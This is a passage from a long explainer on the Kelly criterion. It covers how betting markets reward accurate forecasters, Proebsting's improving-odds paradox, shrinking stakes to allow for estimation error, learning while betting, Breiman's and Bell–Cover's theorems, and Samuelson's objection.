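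Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders who started with equal wealth. Each trader had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the probabilities that a statistician with no prior opinion would have assigned to those beliefs from the same results. The price changed as the evidence came in, although no trader changed their mind.

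They also prove that the price does almost as well as the best trader, whatever the outcomes. They score a forecast by adding up log₂(1/p) over all events, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The price's total score can exceed trader i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the price's score is at most about 6.6 bits worse than the best trader's, over any number of events. The bound holds because a trader who beat the price by more than this would own more than all the money in the market.

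Traders can also change their minds before the result is known. In Beuoy's example, Bob lowers his estimate to 50% after the first quarter of the game, which matches Alice's. His position will pay $61.54 or $28.57 depending on who wins, so at a price of 50 cents it is worth $45.05. He sells his bet back to Alice and keeps that amount whatever the result. In the third quarter Alice raises her estimate to 80%, and Bob follows her a quarter later. By then he has $40.55 left, even though his four estimates and Alice's have the same average accuracy. He loses money because he reaches the same estimates later than she does.

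### Who ends up with the money

Two traders who bet at the same prices face the same payouts, so the prices cancel when one trader's wealth is divided by the other's. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use this to show that if traders n and m keep their stakes fixed, the base-two logarithm of the ratio of n's wealth to m's grows by an average of

D(p||b_m) − D(p||b_n)

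per round. If one trader is closer to the truth than all the others, that trader eventually holds all the wealth. When the true chance is 60%, a trader who knows it gains 0.029 bits per round on a rival who believes 50%, which doubles the ratio of their wealth about every 34 rounds. The trader's own growth slows down as this happens, because the price moves towards 60% and the rival has less money left to lose.

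The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that better forecasters would accumulate wealth and bring prices closer to the true values. Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested this argument in a formal model in 1992. They found that among traders who save at the same rate, one who knows the true probabilities and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth ends up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the most accurate forecaster may not win. For example, a trader who knows that an event has a 60% chance but cares only about expected wealth will stake everything on a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and the first loss will ruin them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the work that followed the 1992 model.

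How much each trader saves also matters. A trader who correctly believes an event has a 60% chance gains about 2% per round on a rival who believes 50%. If the accurate trader spends 3% of their wealth every round and the rival spends nothing, the rival will end up with nearly all the money.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, lets traders choose how much to save. If they are all equally patient, the accurate forecasters become the most prosperous and the inaccurate ones lose their wealth. Blume and Easley later proved that attitudes to risk do not affect who survives, provided traders can bet on every possible event. They explain this with traders who are each certain that a repeated event will happen with a particular long-run frequency. Each is willing to give up all wealth in futures with any other frequency, so only the trader with the correct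 belief has any wealth in the future that occurs. These models assume that traders will not accept a real chance of having nothing to live on, which excludes traders who stake everything.

The result can fail when some bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley describe a market in which optimists push up the price of an asset, and accurate traders respond by spending more now and saving less. Their choice is reasonable, but it eventually leaves them with no share of the wealth.

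Traders who are still learning can also lose to those who learn faster. Easley and colleagues measure a trader's regret, which is how far the logarithm of their wealth falls short of what the best fixed stakes in hindsight would have produced. A trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. Some learning methods have a regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Traders who use them still see their share of the wealth shrink to zero against someone who knows the true probabilities. One such method starts with no opinion about the chance of a yes-or-no event and updates by Bayes' rule. The ratio of its user's wealth to the informed rival's falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

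A trader who starts with a short list of possible probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule can keep up with the informed rival if the true probability is on the list. If every probability on the list is even slightly wrong, the trader's share of the wealth shrinks to zero in competition with any trader whose average regret per round goes to zero.

Blume and Easley distinguish three ways for a market to produce accurate prices. Opposite errors can cancel out, wealth can shift to the traders who forecast best, or traders can learn from prices what others know. The first two can work against each other. Suppose the true chance is 60%, and the only two traders believe 50% and 70% and start with equal wealth. The price starts at 60 cents, which is correct. But 50% is slightly closer to the truth than 70% in relative entropy, so the trader who believes 50% gains about 0.0035 bits per round on the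 other on average. The ratio of their wealth doubles about every 280 rounds, and the price drifts towards 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as a general problem with models in which the market selects the most accurate trader.

Selection also does little to make prices accurate if traders keep disagreeing and nobody's advantage lasts. In a model by Bouchaud and Farmer, described in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), successful bold bets make a few traders extremely rich for a time. The price then depends heavily on their beliefs and may not reflect the true probability.

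A trader who learns from prices may have no reason to bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a rational trader who faces only rational opponents should stake nothing, because the price would already reflect at least as much information as the trader has. They add that in practice people agree to disagree and keep trading.

### Odds that keep improving

The computer scientist Todd Proebsting found a case in which a Kelly bettor seems to stake too much because the odds improve. He sent it to Thorp, who published it in 2008. *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty* (Zambrano, 2014) analyses it in detail.

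A bettor thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. A bookmaker offers 2 to 1, a gross payout of 3 per unit staked, so the Kelly stake is 25% of wealth. After the bettor places this bet, the bookmaker raises the offer to 5 to 1, a payout of 6. Maximising the growth rate now means staking another 22.5% of the original wealth, for a total of 47.5%. If the bookmaker had offered 5 to 1 from the start, the bettor would have staked only 40%. It seems odd to risk more when part of the money is at worse odds.

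This is because the better offer reduces the value of the bet already placed. The bettor will have 0.75 of the original wealth if the event fails and 1.5 if it happens. At 5 to 1, the implied probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6, so this position is worth 0.75 × 5/6 + 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.875. Beuoy shows that a Kelly bettor with existing bets should always bet in proportion to the current value of their position. Here the bettor risks the usual 40% of a smaller bankroll, 0.875, which is 35% of the original wealth. Adding the 12.5% loss in value gives 47.5%.

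The table compares the bettor's options. Wealth is relative to the starting amount.

| What the bettor does | Total staked | Wealth if the event fails | Wealth if it happens | Growth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets at 2 to 1 and adds nothing | 25% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.085 |
| Bets at 2 to 1, then adds 15% at 5 to 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.216 |
| Bets at 2 to 1, then adds 22.5% at 5 to 1 | 47.5% | 0.525 | 2.625 | 0.231 |
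| Waits and bets only at 5 to 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 3 | 0.424 |

After the first bet, adding 22.5% is the best choice. The costly mistake was betting at 2 to 1 when 5 to 1 was coming. A bettor who suspects that the odds will improve should bet less now. If the bettor thinks there is an even chance of one later offer at 5 to 1, the best stake at 2 to 1 is zero.

Thorp extended the example to a bookmaker who offers 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1 and so on. Each new bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.75 if the event fails and by 1.5 if it happens. After ten offers, the bettor has staked 94% of the original wealth and has an even chance of ending with 5.6% of it or about 58 times it. Every offer raises the growth rate by 0.085 bits, so the bettor is right to accept each one as it comes, but the total stake approaches the bettor's entire original wealth.

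Zambrano proves that a bookmaker who knows how a bettor chooses stakes can exploit the bettor. For an event that the bettor thinks has a 50% chance, the bookmaker can offer a schedule of improving odds that leads the bettor to stake any chosen share of wealth, such as 90%, while the gain in growth is as close to zero as the bookmaker likes. The early bets are worth the most to the bettor, so the bookmaker offers poor odds on those and better odds on later ones, much as a shop offers a discount only to customers who have already bought one item at full price. The same method works on anyone who is risk-averse and maximises expected utility, so the weakness is not specific to the Kelly criterion.

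It also works on bettors who stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. A half-Kelly bettor stakes 12.5% at 2 to 1 and another 12.5% at 5 to 1, for a total of 25%, compared with 20% if the bookmaker had offered 5 to 1 from the start. Staking half the Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full amount on a probability halfway between the bettor's own estimate and the one the odds imply. This adjusted estimate falls as the odds improve, but never below 25%, so high enough odds will still make the bet attractive.

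Someone who offers 5 to 1 on an event that a bettor gives a 50% chance may know something the bettor doesn't. Zambrano's solution is for the bettor to lower their estimate towards the probability implied by the odds, and to do so quickly enough as the odds rise. In one version, the new estimate is the geometric mean of the original estimate and the implied probability, which is the square root of their product. A bettor who starts at 50% then lowers their estimate to 41% at 2 to 1 and 29% at 5 to 1. No sequence of offers, however generous, can lead this bettor to stake more than about 19% of their wealth on the event.

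## Betting on probabilities that are only estimated

Real bettors never see the true probabilities. They stake money on estimates from a tipster's record or a statistical model of past games. After a lucky run by the 60% tipster, a bettor may make the mistake from the previous section and believe the tipster is right 70% of the time. The stake then doubles to 40% of wealth, growth falls from 0.029 bits per game to −0.004, and the bettor slowly gets poorer even though the tips are good.

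This mistake is hard to see in the usual records, because the bettor still wins 60% of the games and makes an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, so a friend who bets a flat $10 on every tip makes money. The bettor can spot it by noticing that the bankroll is shrinking even though the bets are profitable on average, or that the calls rated at 70% come true only 60% of the time.

Underestimating the tipster reduces growth about as much as overestimating. A bettor who believes 50% stakes nothing and misses all of the 0.029 bits per game, while one who believes 70% falls short of the maximum by 0.033. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the bettor stakes more when the estimate is too high. Suppose the estimate is 70% in half the games and 50% in the other half, so that it is correct on average. The bettor stakes 40% of wealth when the estimate is 70% and nothing when it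 is 50%, and growth averages −0.002 bits per game. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, makes the same point about choosing among horses, since the ones a bettor overrates tend to look like the best bets.

### How much data an edge needs

A bettor who stakes according to an estimate e instead of the true chance p gives up D(p||e) of growth. For small errors this is close to

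(e − p)² / [2p(1 − p)]

in natural-log units, each of which is 1.44 bits. If e is the share of right tips in m independent past cases, its squared error averages p(1 − p)/m. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so estimating one probability from m cases costs about 1/(2m) units per bet, whatever the probability is.

The 60% tipster's advice is worth 0.0201 of these units per game, so the bettor needs about 25 past cases to break even on average. A 52% tipster's advice is worth 0.0008, so the bettor needs about 625. Halving the margin over 50% quadruples the data needed.

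| True chance at even money | Growth if the bettor knows it (bits) | Cases needed to break even | Cases needed to keep 90% of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | 625 | 6,250 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0.0290 | 25 | 250 |

At the break-even point, the bettor's margin over the odds is about one standard error of the estimate, the typical size of its random error. With 625 cases the standard error is two percentage points, the same as the 52% tipster's margin. About one in six bettors who check this tipster over 625 games will find a record below 50% and start betting against good tips.

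These figures are averages over many possible records. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reviews what statisticians know about the growth lost to estimation error. For large samples, it gives the distribution of this loss as that of a chi-square variable divided by 2m. About two thirds of bettors at the break-even point therefore give up less growth than average and make money, but one in twenty gives up at least nearly four times the average.

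The approximation fails badly for short records. A 60% tipster gets the first five games right about 8% of the time, and a bettor who takes that record literally will stake everything on the sixth. The average cost of using raw frequencies is therefore infinite. The standard fix, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary right tip and one imaginary wrong tip to the record, so five out of five becomes six out of seven. Van der Hoeven and colleagues report that this keeps the average cost below 1/m, twice the approximate figure. After five right tips, the bettor would still stake 71% of their wealth.

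With K possible results and m past cases, estimation error lowers the growth rate by about (K − 1)/(2m). To keep that loss the same, a bettor who estimates the chances of ten horses from their past races against one another needs nine times as many cases as one who estimates the chances of two. The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the chances never change, which is seldom true of horses or football teams.

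A take further increases the number of past cases a bettor needs. At a payout of 1.9, a bettor breaks even at 52.6%, so a 55% tipster gives a margin of only 2.4 points instead of 5. Allowing for games the bettor skips because of a poor estimate, the bettor needs about 300 past cases to profit from this tipster, compared with 100 at even money.

### Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount

The most common remedy is to calculate the Kelly stake and bet a fixed fraction of it, often half. Benter did this in Hong Kong to make his betting less sensitive to estimation error, according to Grady and colleagues. Many bettors stake less because they dislike large swings in wealth, but the practice can also be justified as a correction to the estimate.

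The half-Kelly bettor in the previous section was in effect staking the full Kelly amount on a belief halfway between their own and the probability implied by the odds. In a game without a take, the same holds for any fraction λ. The Kelly stake is then (p − r)/(1 − r), where p is the bettor's belief and r is the probability implied by the odds, and replacing p with λp + (1 − λ)r multiplies the stake by λ. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest setting λ = t/(t + t′) if the bettor's belief rests on t past cases and the market's price is as good as an estimate from t′ cases. A bettor with 100 cases who thinks the market has the equivalent of 300 would then stake a quarter of the Kelly amount.

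The next table shows what smaller stakes do for a bettor who believes 70% at even money.

| True chance | Growth at the full Kelly stake, 40% (bits) | Growth at half, 20% (bits) | Growth at a quarter, 10% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| 65% | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| 60% | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 55% | −0.065 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 50% | −0.126 | −0.029 | −0.007 |

Half Kelly gives up a quarter of full Kelly's growth if the estimate is right. The two grow equally fast when the true margin over the odds is three quarters of what the bettor believes, and half Kelly does better when the margin is smaller. A bettor with no edge loses over time whatever fraction they bet, but loses more slowly with a smaller stake.

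The case for giving the market some weight is strong. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. The LessWrong essay *Never Go Full Kelly* cites Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote after the 2020 presidential race that if FiveThirtyEight gave a candidate 90% and the market gave 62%, his own estimate would be about 80%. At fair odds, betting on his estimate would mean staking 64% of the Kelly amount that FiveThirtyEight's forecast would call for.

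Averaging gives the wrong probability when the bettor and the market have different evidence for the same outcome. In the essay's example, one person thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob is a killer because of a bloody sock, and another thinks 20% because of a conversation she overheard. Someone who learns of both might reasonably go above 40%. Similarly, in the previous section's coin example, the chance is 90.3% when the bettor's 70% signal and the odds-maker's 80% signal agree. Any average of 70% and 80% is below the 80% that the odds imply, so a bettor who averaged them would bet on the wrong side. The bettor needs to combine the evidence first and then, if the result is still uncertain, move the estimate towards the price.

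When the bookmaker takes a cut, fractional Kelly no longer corresponds to mixing the bettor's belief with the market's. Suppose a bookmaker pays 1.9 times the stake on each of two teams, and the bettor gives one of them a 60% chance. Half Kelly stakes 7.8% of the bankroll, the same as full Kelly with a belief halfway between 60% and the break-even chance of 52.6%. But the odds imply a 50% chance once the cut is removed. A bettor who moves halfway to 50% believes 55%, and full Kelly then stakes only 5%.

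### Shrinking the stake to fit the error

Betting half the Kelly stake is an arbitrary choice, and the best fraction depends on how uncertain the estimate is. In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Baker and McHale (2013) hold the true chance of winning fixed, let the bettor's estimate vary randomly around it, and find the fraction of the estimated Kelly stake that gives the highest average growth. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reproduces their calculation for a true chance of 70% at even money. In that case, the best fraction is about half when the estimate has a standard error of 20 percentage points, and close to one when the standard error is 5 points.

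A short formula gives nearly the same answers when edges are small. Let s be the true margin over the odds and τ the standard error of the estimate. If the bettor stakes a fraction k of the estimated Kelly amount, growth is roughly proportional to

k s² − ½ k² (s² + τ²).

The first term is the profit, which comes only from the true margin. The second is the cost of volatility, which depends on the average square of the stakes and so includes the errors. The best fraction is

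k = s² / (s² + τ²).

For Morse's two cases this gives 0.50 and 0.94. When the error is as large as the margin, full Kelly gives no growth on average, and half Kelly gives half the growth of a bettor who knows the true chance. An example is the bettor who believes the chance is 70% in half the games and 50% in the rest. Halving the stakes, to 20% and nothing, raises the growth rate from −0.002 to 0.0145 bits, half of the 0.029 bits that knowing the true chance would give.

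Baker and McHale found that shrinking the stake improved on the plain Kelly rule in a simulation and in data on tennis betting. They also proved that some shrinkage is always best under their model, although Morse notes that the proof requires that the bettor can back either side.

The formula's weakness is that s is unknown. Suppose a tipster has been right in 15 of 25 games, so the estimate is 60% with a standard error of 10 points. If tipsters with a true success rate of 60% are common, the formula gives a fraction of one half, and the bettor stakes 10% of wealth. If tipsters are rarely better than 52%, the fraction is about 4%, and the bettor stakes 0.8%. The record is the same in both cases, so the stake depends mostly on what the bettor knows about tipsters in general. Estimating s from the tipster's own record makes the fraction too large after a lucky run, when the estimated probability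 is also too high.

Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, derive a similar rule for shares. They show that holding a fraction of the Kelly portfolio is approximately the same as holding the full Kelly portfolio calculated from estimated returns that have been moved part of the way towards the interest rate on cash. To test whether this explains why fractional Kelly does well in practice, they ran 1,000 simulated trials with 25 stocks picked at random from large American companies. One portfolio used the adjusted returns and an estimate of how the stocks vary together. The other used unadjusted average returns and the true figures for how the stocks vary together. The first lost far less growth, so Rising and Wyner credit fractional Kelly's success to smaller estimation error rather than lower risk.

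Some Bayesians, who treat uncertainty about a probability as a probability distribution, object to shrinking the stake at all. The expected growth from a stake b is p log₂(1 + b) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − b), which is linear in p. A bettor who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70% therefore expects the same growth from any given stake as one who is sure it is 60%, and both should stake 20%. A commenter makes this argument in the discussion of *Never Go Full Kelly*. The commenter adds that Baker and McHale's method evaluates bets using the true chance, which no bettor knows.

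The essay's author replied that if someone gives every game a 50% chance, their forecasts come true as often as they should, but they still shouldn't bet against the market. The commenter answered that this is because the other side knows more, which is a reason to move the estimate towards the market's price whether or not p is uncertain.

Whether a stake counts as full or fractional Kelly can depend on which estimate the bettor starts from. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Fraction*, consider a bettor who has won 100 of 180 past bets at decimal odds of 1.909. The raw frequency is 55.6%, for which the Kelly stake is 6.7% of the bankroll. If the bettor begins with an opinion equivalent to 50 earlier wins and 50 earlier losses, the average of their updated beliefs is 150/280, or 53.6%. They prove that the stake with the highest expected growth is the full Kelly stake on that average,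 which is 2.5%, or 37% of the stake for the raw frequency. The best stake is different under other measures of loss, such as the squared distance from the true Kelly stake.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) concludes that, for investment systems, moving the estimate towards the odds and reducing the stake are the same correction, so an investor who does both counts the error twice. This is a cautious mistake, but it reduces growth. In the example from Chu and colleagues, a bettor who stakes half of 2.5% to allow for estimation error makes this mistake, unless they have another reason to bet less.

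Half Kelly can also be too cautious when the estimates are good. Metel simulated 2,500 races of each of four kinds and calculated growth from the true chances, which removed the effect of luck in the results. Bettors who knew the true chances gained 27.5 natural-log units in total. Those who used raw estimates gained 18.1, so estimation error reduced their growth by about a third. Half Kelly gained only 13.3. Full Kelly on probabilities averaged over the uncertainty gained 18.5, slightly more than with the raw estimates.

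Metel's assumptions explain why shrinking helped so little. The model's errors were small enough for every factor to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the margins were at least about twice the standard errors and the formula would give only mild shrinkage. The payouts were also unusual, because every horse in a race paid the same and the odds were so low that only a strong favourite was worth backing. In the group with the lowest payout, 1.1 on each of two horses, averaging over the uncertainty raised growth by 15%. Metel also tried refusing any bet with less than a 90% chance of positive growth, but this was too strict and reduced the total gain to 14.6.

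A bettor can sort past bets by estimated edge to check whether they shrank their estimates enough. If the bets with the largest estimated edges fall furthest short of those estimates, the bettor has probably mistaken noise for an edge. If the outcomes they bet on happen more often than the adjusted probabilities implied, the bettor has shrunk the estimates too far and is giving up growth.

### Learning while betting

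A bettor can also start with a tentative estimate and revise it after every result. Beygelzimer and colleagues adjust the Kelly fraction in the same way. The bettor in effect puts half of the bankroll in an account that bets the full Kelly stake on their beliefs and keeps the other half in cash, so the overall stake starts at half Kelly. If the beliefs are good, the betting account comes to hold most of the money and the overall stake approaches full Kelly, but if they are bad, most of the remaining money is in cash and the overall stake shrinks.

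This bettor can never lose more than half of the starting money. They always have at least half of what full Kelly would have produced, so the protection reduces their total growth by at most one bit, however many bets they make. With a belief of 70% and a true chance of 70%, full Kelly gains an average of 11.9 bits over 100 games, and this bettor gains an average of at least 10.9.

Cover (1991), in *Universal Portfolios*, extended this idea to every possible fixed mix of shares. In effect, the investor divides the money among all the mixes and restores each one's proportions every day, without moving money between them. Most of the money ends up in the mixes that have done best, so the investor's long-run growth rate matches that of the best fixed mix, which nobody could have picked in advance.

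For a bet with two outcomes, this amounts to estimating the chance from the results so far and staking the full Kelly amount on it. A standard version, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, adds half a right tip and half a wrong one to the record. Because each bet uses all the earlier results, the bet after m games loses only about 1/(2m) in the natural log of wealth compared with knowing the true chance. Over n bets, these losses add up to roughly ½ ln n, which grows much more slowly than the gain from an edge.

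*Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) covers such shortfalls in gambling and data compression and gives the constants that accompany the logarithm. Over n bets, a bettor who has to learn one unknown probability falls behind someone who knew it from the start by an average of about ½ log₂(0.58n) bits. The table applies this formula to the 60% tipster.

| Number of bets | Total growth of a bettor who knows the 60% (bits) | Average cost of learning (bits) | Learner's growth (bits) |
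|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 4.6 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 6.2 | 284 |

After 100 bets the learner has gained nothing on average, but after 10,000 bets learning has reduced growth by only 2%. With a 52% tipster, the learner needs about 5,000 bets to break even.

Much of the growth lost to estimating the tipster's accuracy is lost in the first few bets. After a single right tip, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule estimates the accuracy at 75% and stakes half of the bankroll on the next one. It stakes this much because it has to work for every possible tipster, including one who is nearly always right. A bettor who starts with 50 imaginary right tips and 50 wrong ones, as Chu and colleagues do, stakes only 1% after the first right tip. This bettor gains about 1.3 bits over 100 games with the 60% tipster, and breaks even with the 52% tipster after about 1,000 games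 instead of 5,000. However, this bettor is slower to recognise a good tipster. If 75 of the first 100 tips are right, the bettor estimates the accuracy at 62.5% and stakes 25% of the bankroll, when the record alone would justify 50%.

The bettor can also avoid the early losses by watching for a while without betting, because the results are public either way. The bettor gives up only the growth that betting on those games would have provided, which is very little if the tipster is weak.

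*Universal Portfolios with Side Information* (Cover and Ordentlich, 1996) shows how the shortfall from having to learn the right stakes grows with the number of values a signal can take. The investor in the paper learns a separate mix for each value. For bets on two teams and a signal with k values, the investor falls short of the best stakes in hindsight by at most (k/2) log₂(n + 1) + k bits over n games, whatever the order of the results. A tipster who names one of two teams sends a signal with two values, so the limit over 1,000 games is 12 bits, or 0.012 per game. If the bettor divides the games into ten types and learns the right stakes for each, the limit rises to 60 bits, or 0.06 per game. That is twice what the 60% tipster's advice is worth, so a bettor who splits the data too finely can lose more while learning the stakes than the extra detail adds.

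## What the long run guarantees, and what to do when bets are few

Every growth rate so far is an average over an endless series of bets, and Kelly's claim that his gambler will get ahead and stay ahead is also about an endless series. His proof covers only rivals who always divide their money the same way after a given signal. Kelly acknowledged at the end of his paper that "theorems remain to be proved" about strategies that change over time.

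### Rivals who vary their stakes

Breiman proved the first of these theorems in 1961. It lets the rival choose each stake in any way that doesn't require knowing future results, such as betting more after losses. If rounds are independent and the chances and payouts don't change, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's settles at a finite value, which is zero if the rival keeps staking a clearly different share. If the rival stakes 25% on the first ten tips and then copies the Kelly bettor, the ratio stays where it was after ten games, which may be above one.

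Breiman also showed that other strategies may reach a distant goal sooner on average than Kelly betting, but only by a limited number of bets, however distant the goal. With the 60% tipster, a thousandfold gain takes roughly 340 games at the Kelly stake and 460 at half that stake.

Such results rest mainly on a fact that Barron and Cover used to bound the loss from mistaken beliefs. If S* is the Kelly bettor's wealth factor for one round and S is anyone else's, S/S* averages at most 1. This holds in every round whatever happened before, so the ratio of the two fortunes also averages at most 1 after any number of rounds. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can't reach 10 more than 10% of the time. A rival therefore has at most a 10% chance of being ten times as rich as the Kelly bettor at the end, and the same limit applies to the chance of ever being that far ahead.

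In 1988, Paul Algoet and Cover dropped the assumption that rounds are independent. In Cover's summary, when a market's statistical pattern stays the same over time, the investor should maximise the expected logarithm of each round's wealth factor, given everything that has happened so far. No other strategy has a higher long-run growth rate. This follows from the bound on the ratio. After n rounds, a rival has at most a 1/n² chance of being n² times richer. The sum of these chances over all n is finite, so with probability one the rival is that far ahead only finitely often. A lead of n² adds (2 log₂ n)/n bits per round to the growth rate, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

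### How much luck is left

None of these theorems gives a number of bets after which the Kelly bettor will be ahead. With the tipster who is right 60% of the time and a stake of 20%, the bettor needs at least 56 right tips in 100 to make money, and gets 55 or fewer about 18% of the time.

| Number of bets | Typical wealth at the Kelly stake (start = 1) | Chance of being behind, Kelly stake | Chance of being behind, half Kelly |
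|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 18% | 6% |
| 400 | 3,100 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 560 million | under 0.1% | about one in a million |

With a weaker tipster, the chance of being behind is nearly the same once typical wealth has grown by the same factor. When edges are small, the Kelly bettor's growth rate per bet, in natural-log units, is half the variance that each bet adds to the logarithm of wealth, so the total expected growth determines the chance of being behind. That chance falls to about 2% only when typical wealth is about 3,000 times the starting amount. With a tipster who is right 52% of the time, that takes about 10,000 games.

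The losses along the way can be large too. A rival who never bets has at most a 50% chance of ever being twice as rich as the Kelly bettor, so the Kelly bettor has at most a 50% chance of ever falling to half the starting money. With the 60% tipster, the chance is between 40% and 50%, because the bettor's wealth moves in steps of a fifth and usually jumps past the halfway mark. At half Kelly, the chance is between 9% and 12%. The rule's supporters don't dispute this risk. World Scientific, describing a collection of papers on the Kelly criterion that Thorp edited with Leonard MacLean and William Ziemba, warns of "considerable losses a small percent of the time".

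### A contest over a single bet

Robert Bell and Cover asked in 1980 whether the Kelly stake has any merit in the short run. They considered two players who each start with a dollar, bet on the same events, and care only about finishing with more money than the other.

The Kelly stake alone does badly in this contest. Over two games, the Kelly bettor turns $1 into $1.44 if both tips are right, $0.96 if one is, and $0.64 if neither is. A rival can stake 42.9% on the first tip, then 20% on the second if the first was right, or everything if it was wrong. In the same three cases, the rival ends with $1.71, $1.14 and nothing. The rival finishes 19% ahead unless both tips are wrong, and so wins 84% of the time. Over ten games, the same approach beats the Kelly bettor 99.99% of the time, but only by about a hundredth of a percent.

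Bell and Cover let each player first exchange the dollar for a random sum that averages a dollar. The Kelly bettor should draw an amount U, spread evenly between zero and two dollars, and then bet the Kelly stake, which multiplies it by S*. If the rival turns the dollar into V and then multiplies it by S, the rival finishes ahead when U is less than V × S/S*. Because U is spread evenly, the chance of this is at most half the average of V × S/S*. That average is at most 1, so no rival wins more than half the time. With the random draw, a tiny lead from betting barely raises the chance of winning. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, a forum essay, states that any other strategy beats Kelly at most half the time, which is true only if the Kelly bettor makes this draw.

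In 1988, Bell and Cover extended the result to other contests in which the prize depends on the ratio of the two fortunes. The same bets are optimal in all of these contests, though the best random draw depends on the prize.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor almost surely ends up ahead, but denied that everyone should therefore want to bet that way. He argued this in 1971 and again in 1979, the second time in a paper written in words of one syllable. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, calls it a classic warning against treating logarithmic growth as a universal criterion.

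The argument uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. In this theory, each person has a utility function, which assigns a value to every level of wealth, and chooses the bet with the highest average value. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their wealth. With the 60% tipster, their best stake is 38.5%, almost twice the Kelly stake and just below the level at which growth stops. Each bet at this stake multiplies the average square root of wealth by 1.0198, compared with 1.0150 at the Kelly stake. After 100 bets, the average is 7.1 times its starting value at the larger stake and 4.4 times at the Kelly stake. The Kelly bettor is richer than this person 82% of the time after 100 bets and 99.9% of the time after 1,000, but this person still prefers the larger stake, and more strongly as the number of bets increases.

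Cautious people have the opposite objection, that Kelly stakes too much. Suppose someone wants the average of one divided by final wealth to be as small as possible. With a 60% tipster, the Kelly stake multiplies this average by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1 per bet, so a lifetime of Kelly betting is worth no more to this person than not betting. Someone even more cautious would rather not bet at all than bet the Kelly stake.

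*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that in Samuelson's counter-examples, which he developed partly with the economist Robert Merton, the average utility depends mainly on events whose probability vanishes over time. The square-root example fits this description. Over 1,000 bets, the larger stake's advantage comes mostly from histories in which about 692 or more tips are right, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The Kelly bettor almost always ends with more money, and therefore a larger square root.

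This reply is good over 1,000 bets but weak over 100. The cautious person's average over 100 Kelly bets depends mainly on histories with about 50 right tips, and the chance of 50 or fewer right tips is 2.7%, which few people would call negligible. The same paper acknowledges that the time available in economic problems is often not very long.

Thorp and Cover defended the rule without claiming that money has logarithmic value. Thorp relied on Breiman's theorems, which concern money and time and hold for any utility function. Cover relied on the contest he analyzed with Bell, where the only thing that matters is who has more money. *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) notes that Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, had supported growth-optimal investment in a 1959 book. The same paper criticizes the expected-utility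 approach because an investor's best choice typically depends on a rather arbitrary time horizon.

Samuelson's side accepts the theorems and agrees that people with logarithmic utility should follow the rule. Kelly's defenders accept that the rule can lose a lot of money and that many people would rather stake less. The two sides disagree about whether a near-certainty of ending up richer gives someone a reason to change their preferences, which no theorem about wealth can settle.

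*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) describes a later version of the dispute. Supporters of growth-rate maximisation complain that expected utility theory can't explain why a person has one utility function and not another. They derive the function from how wealth builds up. Maximising growth is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth if winnings compound, and the same as maximising average wealth if they only add up.

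The second case is Kelly's gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week. He stakes the whole dollar every week, and with probability one he eventually gets ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. After 100 weeks with the 60% tipster, he is ahead about 97% of the time, and his average gain is $20. Once he is free to reinvest, he should stake 20% of his money, though his feelings about money haven't changed. The example doesn't refute Samuelson, because someone with logarithmic utility and a few thousand dollars in the bank would also stake the whole dollar, which is such a small part of their wealth. The two theories disagree about the weekly bet only when it is large compared with what the bettor owns.

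### Stakes for other tastes for risk

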